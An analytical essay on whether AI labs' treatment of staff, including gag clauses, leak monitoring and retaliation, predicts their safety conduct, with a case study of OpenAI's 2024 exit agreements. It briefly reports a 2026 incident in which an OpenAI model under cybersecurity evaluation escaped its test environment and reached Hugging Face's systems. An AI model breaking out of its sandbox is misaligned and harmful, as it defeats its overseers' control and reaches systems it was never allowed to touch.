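# Does an AI Lab's Treatment of Its Own Staff Predict Its Safety Conduct?

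## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

AI labs are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like most technology companies, they require their staff to keep secrets. Some also search staff messages for the source of leaks, and some have forbidden departing staff to criticise them. The question is whether knowing how a lab treats its staff helps a regulator, journalist or investor predict more accurately how it will handle the risks it creates for everyone else.

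Treatment of staff is an appealing predictor because direct evidence of safety conduct is scarce. Outsiders can't watch a lab decide to cut a test short. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, observes that most of what anyone knows about developers' practices is what the developers chose to disclose. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they make public. The average score was 47% for information about the risks of their models and 31% for what they do to reduce those risks.

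Outsiders usually learn more about a lab's disputes with its staff than about its safety tests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety researchers went public in early October 2026, just after OpenAI dismissed them. They alleged that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders could not tell from the two statements who was right, but within days they could learn that there was a dispute and what it was about.

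Staff are also the main source of unauthorised information. Whistleblowing is when current or former staff report suspected wrongdoing or danger, either inside the company or to outsiders. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), at least 90% of the cases involved an employee of the organisation at fault. A lab's treatment of its staff may be a clue to its safety conduct, but it also affects how much other evidence comes out, which makes its value as a clue hard to measure.

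### The staff practices

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. For example, it can stop an engineer from telling a competitor how the lab trained its latest model, and few people object to that. American law limits this secrecy. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, in order to report suspected lawbreaking, is immune from liability under trade secret law. But the exception only helps people who know about it and trust it. Thomas Le Bonniec, who worked for an Apple subcontractor, at first struggled to come forward about the privacy practices of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, because of a restrictive NDA (Fortune, 2023).

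A nondisparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with information that is already public. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who reported on OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, said in remarks reproduced by Whistleblower Network News that a former employee might break the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was of low quality. Such clauses can last for life. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) described a lifelong clause at Google DeepMind that staff were challenging and that Google said it would ease for new hires.

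Suppose a former employee says that the lab has found a cheaper way to train its next model. That breaks an NDA but not a nondisparagement agreement, because it reveals a secret without criticizing the lab. If the same person says that the safety paper the lab published last week is poor, only a nondisparagement agreement forbids it, because the remark reveals no secret. Both contracts forbid the person from saying that an unpublished test showed the lab's safeguards failing, which is the remark an outsider would most want to hear. In that case the lab can truthfully say that it is protecting confidential information while it suppresses a warning. A nondisparagement clause is therefore easier to interpret than an NDA. A company may have ordinary motives for one, such as avoiding a public row with somebody it has just paid to leave, but it can't be protecting trade secrets when it bans criticism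 of a public document.

Employee monitoring means tracking what staff do on devices, networks or premises, for security, discipline or productivity. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes one example, relying on a report in The Information from one unnamed source. OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds news articles about the company's internal affairs into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system then lists files and channels containing the leaked information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

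Monitoring is hard to score because some of it is good safety practice. A lab has to stop people from stealing its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and Bommasani and colleagues list insider threat detection among the security measures that developers should be more open about. But a search of staff email could identify a thief or the person who told a journalist about a skipped test. We can therefore infer very little from a lab's monitoring unless we know what it is looking for and what it does to the people it finds.

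Retaliation is punishing a person for raising a concern, for example by dismissal, demotion or legal threat. The motive is hard to establish. OpenAI and its three former researchers agree that the dismissals happened but disagree about the reason, as is usual in such disputes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, discuss another OpenAI dismissal and conclude that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. One legal remedy is to shift the burden of proof. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI known as SB 53, does this for staff who handle the gravest risks. Once such an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. An outside evaluator has no court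 to decide the motive, and should record alleged and established retaliation separately.

An internal reporting channel lets staff raise concerns inside the company. SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous one, to send the person who used it a monthly update on the investigation, and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The value of such a channel depends on the details. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" there is a danger or a violation to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch and then loses their anonymity may have no claim under that section of the law.

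### External safety conduct

External safety conduct is what a lab does about risks to people outside it: testing, building safeguards, disclosing honestly, keeping its commitments and handling incidents. Much of this stays hidden, so a forecast has to be about the part that leaves a record. SB 53 now makes some of that record mandatory.

For example, the law requires a large developer to publish, by the day it releases a new model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. An outsider can check whether the summary appeared on time. Its quality is harder to judge, because many shallow tests can be less useful than one thorough test. Bommasani and colleagues want to know how long and how deeply outside testers had access, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose.

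Commitments are easier to follow. A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own rules. Anyone can compare two versions, but interpreting the changes takes judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and promised continuous adversarial testing of its safeguards instead. Some readers will count that as a dropped commitment and others as an improved one, so an evaluator needs to fix the scoring rule before seeing which lab made each change.

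Incident counts are a worse measure of a lab's safety conduct than they look. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, which it defines by the computing power they use in training, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But it exempts those reports from the state's public records law, and the yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated, so the public will not see figures for each lab. The remaining evidence is mostly voluntary disclosure, and a lab may have a high count because it is careless or because it is candid.

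Another outcome to consider is whether a lab's safeguards hold. Sayidali and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of the software company Hugging Face. A failure like that is about as clear an outcome as this subject offers. A year without reported failures is much weaker evidence, since the safeguards may have worked, nothing may have tested them, or a failure may not have become known outside the lab.

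### What prediction requires

To test whether a staff practice predicts any of these outcomes, someone has to record the practice before the outcome occurs. Most anecdotes go wrong here. After a scandal, reporters look hard at the company and find harsh contracts and unhappy former employees, but they don't look as hard at companies that had no scandal. The harsh contracts then seem to have predicted the scandal, even though reporters found them only because of it.

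The evaluator also has to measure safety conduct independently of staff treatment, and lab ratings can combine the two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores "speak-up culture", and gave OpenAI's framework 25% on that item because its policy on raising concerns guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Including this item in a safety rating is reasonable, but anyone who compares staff treatment with the total score will find some agreement simply because the score already includes it. A similar problem arises when a single aggrieved former employee is the source for reports of both retaliation and poor testing.

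If a gag clause works, outsiders hear of fewer lapses at the lab that uses it, and the lab looks safer than it is. Such clauses can also affect the people who evaluate labs. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, asked former lab staff to state publicly whether non-disparagement agreements bound them. It named people who had gone on to senior posts at government AI safety institutes, and argued that the public could hardly trust them to evaluate a company they might be legally unable to criticise. So even a strong link between gag clauses and bad conduct could look weak, or even reversed, in the data.

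Finally, the practice has to add something to what was already known. If a lab has broken three commitments in two years, an outsider expects a fourth without reading its employment contracts. The useful comparison is between a forecast made from the public record alone and one made from the public record plus the staff practice. (The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, puts a number on the gain.)

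An evaluator who has done all of this can still go wrong. Suppose three of six labs make departing staff sign nondisparagement agreements, and over the next two years those three, and only those three, drop a published safety commitment. This is a perfect correlation, meaning that in these six labs the two things always occur together.

The match could still be luck. There are 20 ways to choose three labs out of six, so three labs drawn at random would match the three with agreements one time in 20, which makes a perfect match fairly impressive. But if only two of the three labs that dropped a commitment had the agreements, the result would be unremarkable, because a random draw does at least that well in 10 of the 20 cases, or half the time. The number of frontier labs is about this small, and real patterns are seldom perfect. In January 2026, LawAI found only one company, OpenAI, that publicly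 met SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, so the richest set of legally required records then covered just that company.

The pattern could also come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both the agreements and the dropped commitments. Perhaps the three labs with agreements are the biggest. Big companies have more lawyers, who write stricter contracts, and they have published more commitments, so they have more to drop. The agreements would still predict which labs drop commitments, but an outsider wouldn't need them, because anyone can see which labs are big. The agreements would be valuable if the confounder were something outsiders can't observe, such as a chief executive who treats every objection as disloyalty.

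Causation may also run in reverse. Suppose the three labs dropped their commitments first, staff complained to the press, and management then brought in the agreements to stop the complaints. An undated table of the six labs would look the same. The agreements would then be a result of past misconduct, and they would help a forecast only if labs that drop one commitment tend to drop another.

Whether a lab's treatment of its staff affects its safety conduct, or only correlates with it, matters most to someone who wants to intervene. An investor can use a correlation without understanding its cause. A legislator who bans nondisparagement agreements to make AI safer will succeed only if the agreements, or the silence they produce, contribute to worse conduct. If they are only a symptom, the ban would take away a warning sign for outsiders without improving conduct.

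### Three claims

People who say that a lab's treatment of its staff "predicts" its safety conduct may mean any of three things, and there can be good evidence for one and almost none for another.

The warning claim is that bad treatment of staff signals bad external conduct. The assurance claim is that good treatment signals good conduct. One signal can be much more informative than the other, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose someone follows several labs for a combined 20 lab-years, one lab-year being one lab watched for one year. In 4 of those lab-years the lab retaliated against staff, and in 3 of the 4 cases it broke a safety commitment the year after. In the other 16 there was no known retaliation, and a broken commitment followed in 8. Overall, a broken commitment followed 11 of the 20 lab-years, or 55%. News of retaliation should therefore raise an outsider's estimate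 of the chance of a broken commitment from 55% to 75%, which is a useful change. The absence of such news should lower it only to 50%, which is too small a change to be of much use. In practice, "no known retaliation" will also include some retaliation that nobody heard about, which weakens the assurance further.

The timing claim is that changes in treatment come before changes in conduct. For instance, a lab might tighten its exit contracts in spring and cut back its testing by autumn. To test the claim, an evaluator compares a lab with its own past, which rules out fixed features such as its country or founders as explanations, but not other changes in the same months, such as a new investor or a rival's product launch. This is the claim a regulator would most like to be true, because it would leave time to act. It is also the hardest to test, because both changes need dates, and the staff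 practice has to be dated from when outsiders could have learned of it. If a clause becomes public five years after the lab introduced it, outsiders could not have used it as a warning during those years. Google's promise to ease its terms for new hires is a more useful data point because International Business Times UK reported it while the dispute was still going on. Anyone can now record the date and a prediction about Google DeepMind's safety conduct over the following year, then check whether the prediction was right.

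## Why treatment of staff might predict safety conduct, and why it might not

A lab's treatment of its staff could correlate with its safety conduct for at least four reasons. People tend to confuse them because each would make harsh labs look careless. But they imply different outcomes when a lab rewrites its contracts or replaces its chief executive, so evidence can favour one over another.

### Silent staff can't warn anyone

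The people who run a lab's tests often know things that its managers don't. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. The person who does spot one will probably be an engineer investigating odd test results. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, similarly write that the people who carry out a safety framework know whether the lab is following it, but senior managers, directors and employees on other projects may know little more than the public does.

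For a warning to work, someone has to notice a hazard, decide to mention it, and reach a person who has the power to act and does so. Bad treatment of staff interferes with the second step, the decision to speak. An engineer who has watched a colleague lose their job over a complaint may say nothing to a manager, and one who has signed a nondisparagement agreement may say nothing to a journalist after leaving.

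An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Ten employees work close to a hazard, and each has a 50% chance of noticing it. In an open lab, an employee who notices the hazard has a 60% chance of reporting it, so each employee has a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) of making a report. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one report is about 97%. In a fearful lab, an employee who notices the hazard has only a 10% chance of reporting it, so each employee has a 5% chance of making a report. The chance that all ten stay silent is then about 60%, and the chance of at least one report falls to about 40%.

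The gap is wider if managers act only when three or more people report the same hazard. In that case, the open lab acts 62% of the time and the fearful lab about 1%.

This arithmetic assumes that employees notice and speak up independently of one another, which is unlikely in a real lab. For example, the hazard might show up only in a single test, which the lab has a 50% chance of running and whose results all ten people would read. Then either everyone notices the hazard or nobody does, and the chance of at least one report is about 50% in the open lab and 33% in the fearful one. Fear matters much less in this case because half the time nobody has anything to report.

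Fear can also spread, and then the simple calculation is too optimistic. One well-publicised dismissal may silence all ten people at once. If nobody dares to speak on nine occasions out of ten, and everybody who notices speaks on the tenth, the average willingness to speak is still 0.1, but the chance of a report is 10% and not 40%. Employees who know that nine colleagues saw the same thing may also each leave it to somebody else. (It can go the other way too, since one person who speaks up safely makes it easier for the next.)

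If poor treatment affects safety mainly by keeping staff silent, it should predict failures that employees could see and managers could not, such as a test that a team quietly skipped. It should be a poor guide to risks that management chooses to take, because managers already know about them. A lab with harsh contracts should also do better if its staff can raise concerns without going through their managers. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports to the board of directors and takes whistleblowers' concerns, but warns that senior management can capture it. Staff could also speak to outside reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had not shared with upper management, but expect some to censor themselves.

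### The same people make both decisions

At a young company, the executive who approves the exit contracts may also approve the release dates. An executive who is impatient with criticism from staff will probably also be impatient with an employee who wants another month of testing. Commercial pressure can make even patient executives behave this way. A lab that is about to raise money wants good news and quick releases, which gives it a reason to quiet its critics and shorten its tests. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already deployed. A rival's launch could then loosen a lab's safety standards and also make its managers more anxious about leaks.

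On this account, the treatment of staff would predict safety conduct without causing it, because both depend on how the people in charge respond when someone gets in their way. Outsiders can't observe that, but the treatment of staff gives them a clue to it.

If a lab's leadership and finances shape both its staff policy and its safety conduct, the two should change at about the same time, soon after a new chief executive arrives or money runs short. The link should also hold for risks that management knowingly takes, which can't be explained by staff keeping quiet about problems. It should be strongest at labs whose founders still make most decisions. A lab inside a very large company, such as Google DeepMind, is a weaker test because the parent company's legal department may write contracts for people whose work it has never seen.

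### The people who would have objected leave

The economist Albert O. Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who see an organisation getting worse can leave it ("exit") or complain and try to improve it ("voice"). Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When a state school declines, for example, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it may move their children to a private school.

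Something similar could happen at a lab with 200 researchers, 40 of whom would usually argue for more testing. If half of those 40 leave after a dispute over safety, along with a tenth of the others, 20 of the remaining 164 researchers would usually argue for more testing. Their share has dropped from 20% to 12% without anyone changing their mind. It will keep falling if cautious applicants hear about the dispute and go elsewhere.

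Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that keeps people in an organization and gives voice more time to have an effect. Labs can also retain staff without that attachment by granting shares that employees lose if they leave early. But an employee who stays for the shares has little reason to start a public argument that could lower the shares' value, so low turnover doesn't prove that people are speaking up.

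If this mechanism is at work, decisions will get worse some months or years after safety-minded people leave, and losing a few senior safety staff will matter more than high turnover in the sales team. Causation may run in reverse here too, with people leaving because decisions have already got worse, but their departure would still alert outsiders who couldn't see those decisions. Departing staff can also warn the public, unless they have signed away the right to. Some will take their caution to another lab, so their departure need not make the industry as a whole less safe.

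### Criticism costs more when there is more to hide

A lab that lets its former staff criticise it takes a risk, which is larger if they have a lot to criticise. Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab would each gain $3 million from allowing criticism, because good researchers prefer to work at labs that allow it. The careful lab expects the criticism to cost it $1 million, while the careless lab expects it to cost $10 million. The careful lab will therefore allow criticism and the careless one will forbid it. Economists call such a choice a signal, because an outsider can tell which lab is which from their contracts alone.

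The theory depends on the size of the gain from allowing criticism. If the gain were $12 million, both labs would allow criticism, and if it were $500,000, neither would. In both cases the contracts would be identical, so an outsider couldn't use them to tell the labs apart. A lab may also fear criticism unrelated to safety, such as complaints about its finances or a founder's temper. And a clause banning criticism can affect where researchers choose to work only if they know about it, so a secret clause doesn't fit the theory well.

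If labs do reveal themselves this way, voluntary openness should be more informative than openness required by law. A ban on criticism should become stronger evidence against a lab as rivals drop theirs, because keeping it then hurts recruitment more. A lab that suddenly tightens its terms for staff, with no leak or new law to explain it, may have something new to hide, which would support the timing claim.

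### Secrecy and monitoring also protect the public

A lab that treats its staff well is still unsafe if anyone can walk out with the model weights. Homewood and colleagues warn that theft of the weights threatens national security, and that the unwritten knowledge of how to build a model is similarly sensitive. A thief has no obligation to keep the lab's safeguards. On this view, the labs that look harshest toward their staff may be those that take the danger most seriously.

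A recent arrest shows why labs worry about insiders. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on 9 October 2026. On 30 September, OpenAI had found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. According to the complaint, office cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. He had also queried a productivity tool about meeting rooms and calendars, according to the complaint. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

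Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial will begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). He is not charged with espionage. Prosecutors found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on his computer, many of them about possible trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of CNBC reporting, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets.

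Officials have made larger claims than the charge supports. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the US attorney calling the arrest "a matter of national security". But the judge who granted bail in November said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The complaint doesn't say what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings.

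The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced an earlier indictment of Linwei Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged that Ding took AI technology from Google while secretly working for two companies based in China.

Whatever the jury decides about Alfozan, somebody hid a recorder in an executive conference room, so a lab has good reason to monitor its premises. The evidence in the complaint came largely from cameras and from queries in a work tool. The case gives less support to some other practices. A nondisparagement agreement would not have kept a recorder out of the room, and nothing in the public account suggests that reading employees' messages to journalists would have helped.

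NDAs are easier to defend, because they sometimes let a lab tell its staff more. Homewood and colleagues suggest letting employees who sign an NDA read a lightly redacted report on whether the lab is following its safety framework. Without the NDA, the lab might show the report only to its board.

Even sensible security makes warnings less likely. If a lab limits access to a project so that three people rather than ten can notice the hazard, the chance of at least one report drops from 97% to 66% in the open lab and from 40% to 14% in the fearful one. The lab can recover some of this by bringing in outside reviewers, but that creates a security risk of its own. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

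If security is the real motive, a lab's rules should be tightest where its secrets are most valuable, and stricter labs should have fewer thefts. Security can't explain why a lab would ban criticism of public documents or monitor staff to find out who has talked to a regulator.

### Four more reasons for doubt

A start-up's first employment agreement may come from a template that its law firm has used for years, and the founders may never have read the clause that later embarrasses them. If so, contracts should vary more with the law firm and the date of founding than with the lab's approach to safety. The lab's response when somebody points out the clause is then better evidence of its safety conduct than the clause itself. An oversight is easy to correct, so a lab that defends the clause, or threatens to enforce it, has made a choice that an outsider can hold against it.

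A lab can also treat its researchers well simply because they are hard to replace. Few people can train a frontier model, and rival labs will hire them within days, so even a lab with no interest in safety has to pay them well and put up with their opinions. This seriously weakens the assurance claim, because good treatment may show only that researchers have bargaining power. It weakens the warning claim less. If competition for researchers pushes every lab to treat them well, a lab that punishes them anyway risks losing people it needs, and outsiders should ask why. The argument also implies that labs will treat contractors and junior staff worse than star researchers, and that everyone's treatment will get worse when jobs become scarce. How a lab treats people it could easily replace may therefore be more informative.

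A company can also treat its staff well and handle safety badly, because safety takes technical skill as well as goodwill. The OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in 2026 did so through a previously unknown vulnerability, which fairer exit contracts would not have fixed. And a brutal employer may run excellent tests because it fears lawsuits. If this objection is right, staff treatment should predict failures of honesty, such as a misleading safety report, much better than failures of engineering.

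Finally, open workplaces produce more visible complaints. Suppose that, of the two invented labs, the open one faces 10 hazards in a year and the fearful one faces 20. If staff report 97% of hazards at the open lab and 40% at the fearful one, the open lab has about 10 reports and the fearful lab has 8, despite having twice as many hazards. Hospital researchers have met the same problem in well-run teams that report more errors. A count of complaints is therefore nearly useless without some idea of how safe staff feel complaining. An outsider learns more from what happened to the people who complained and whether the lab fixed what they complained about.

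### Telling the explanations apart

Studying labs before and after a new law bans nondisparagement agreements would distinguish these accounts better than any comparison of labs at a single moment. So would studying a lab that used to punish dissent before and after a chief executive who welcomes it takes over.

| Explanation | After a legal ban on the agreements | After a new chief executive arrives |
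|---|---|---|
| Silence hides hazards | More warnings, then fewer hidden failures | Conduct improves once staff believe it is safe to speak |
| The same leaders decide both | Little change in conduct | Treatment and conduct improve together |
| Safety-minded staff leave | Little change unless the agreements were driving people out | Slow improvement, as the lab rehires |
| Openness is a signal | Contracts stop distinguishing careful labs from careless ones | Contracts loosen only if there is less to hide |
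| Secrecy protects the weights | No effect on theft, since NDAs remain | Security stays tight |
| Lawyers copied the clause | No change in conduct | The clause stays until somebody notices it |

Several of these can be true at one lab, and a mixed result can still be informative. If a ban led to a sudden increase in warnings from staff but did not improve conduct, the most likely explanation would be that management already knew about the hazards.

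## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 and its conduct afterwards

On 17 May 2024, outsiders learned what OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. There is a fair amount of evidence about OpenAI's safety conduct from before and after the disclosure, so we can ask what an outsider could have predicted from the agreements that day.

### How the agreements worked

In the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned. It was probably worth millions of dollars.

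A second Vox report a few days later drew on internal documents. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, according to extracts reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a representative replied that OpenAI needed a signature within the seven days. Another employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him it could prevent him from selling it. OpenAI was a private company, and employees could usually sell only when it arranged a sale. The new threat was therefore nearly as serious as the first, and it still let OpenAI truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity.

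People who signed the agreement were banned from mentioning it, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for a lack of complaints. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out this risk and estimated that more than 500 people may have signed.

It is less clear how much the agreements silenced people. One former employee, who had moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, commented on the forum post that the threat of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed the clause allowed reasonable, factual criticism. In their experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power over people's careers did more to keep researchers quiet. This is one person's account, and they had sold their equity the year before. But if it is typical, a lab could drop its nondisparagement clause and hear very little new criticism.

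Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than people. Sayidali and colleagues write that he risked nearly $2 million in equity and that the company backed down after the press coverage. Because he never signed, he could publicly confirm what he thought his refusal had cost him.

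### Did OpenAI's leaders know?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 18 May that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

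The documents that Vox published make this harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested units. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the holding company that handled employees' equity, and several passages in those papers gave OpenAI very broad power to cancel that equity or block its sale. Vox asked how the clauses got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

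Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them, so the signatures show only that Altman and Kwon had the chance to know. The conduct of the people who ran the process is stronger evidence. A founder might overlook a clause copied from a law firm's template, but somebody at OpenAI wrote privately to departing staff that spring to insist that they sign by the deadline, and when they resisted the first threat, OpenAI switched to a second.

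On 23 May, six days after the first Vox report, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the clause, except those whose agreements bound both sides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Another commenter on the canaries post said that the release email freed them to criticise OpenAI but apparently not to mention the agreement, so they had to ask the company for permission to say that it had released them.

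### The letter, the complaint and the new policy

On 4 June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to stop using equity to punish it. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Companies were to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

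Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, although OpenAI had dropped the nondisparagement clause 12 days earlier. Current employees also risk being dismissed, not just being bound by an exit contract.

In July the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules forbid companies from hindering reports to it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's earlier NDAs and review its efforts to comply with the rules. Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs* says they alleged that OpenAI had required staff to waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation, and requested a fine for each improper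 agreement. Grassley (2024), a US senator and longtime campaigner on whistleblowing, then wrote to Altman to request the revised agreements and to ask how often since 2023 employees had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities. An outsider assessing OpenAI that summer should have treated the breach of securities rules as only an allegation.

OpenAI later published its Raising Concerns Policy, which explains how staff can report problems. In July 2025 it was still the only company to have published such a policy among those rated for safety in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). OpenAI (2026) published a revised version on 12 January 2026 without listing the changes in its announcement. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC. Staff can also report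 anonymously by phone or online at any hour through the "Integrity Line".

This gives the letter's signatories only part of what they wanted. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, only "certain issues" may reach the board's audit committee, and there is no independent expert body. Staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The security team's involvement is questionable because that team also reportedly searches staff messages for the source of leaks.

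OpenAI introduced the Integrity Line in April 2024, the month before the Vox report, so it was improving its internal channel at about the same time as it was pressing departing staff to sign the agreements. An evaluator who looked at only one of these would have misjudged how OpenAI treated its staff.

### Conduct before and after 17 May 2024

Two of the lapses that critics most often cite had already happened by the time outsiders heard about the agreements. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never came close to receiving that share and that managers routinely rejected its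 requests for more computing power. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The company had never specified how to calculate the 20%, and one source said the team did not know whether it would get equal amounts each year or most of it in the fourth. This ambiguity is a weak defence, though, because OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year.

Kahn's article came out on 21 May, four days after Piper's. His sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. The equity threat therefore made people more cautious but did not prevent the story from being published.

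The other lapse concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. A member of the testing team said the week had been enough, and that managers had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. Employees had expected the model to pass, so the complaint was mainly that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

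Testing time became an issue again in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI pointed to its automated tests, which do save time, and a company that updates its models more often can't spend six months testing each one. Even so, a tester at the time called the change reckless.

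The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that the framework would no longer cover the risk that models could persuade or manipulate people, which the company would handle through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the adjustment and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

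Experts disagreed about the revision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given extra training for a particular use). Others welcomed clearer risk categories and more attention to AI systems that evade safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible, but objects that the framework does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so commits the company to little. Goldman and Kahn also report that OpenAI had just released its GPT-4.1 model without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

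In July 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI second overall. The institute credited OpenAI with sharing more detail about outside evaluations and with testing its models before adding safeguards, which shows what the models can do if the safeguards fail. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called its evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions that helped METR judge whether its test results were misleading.

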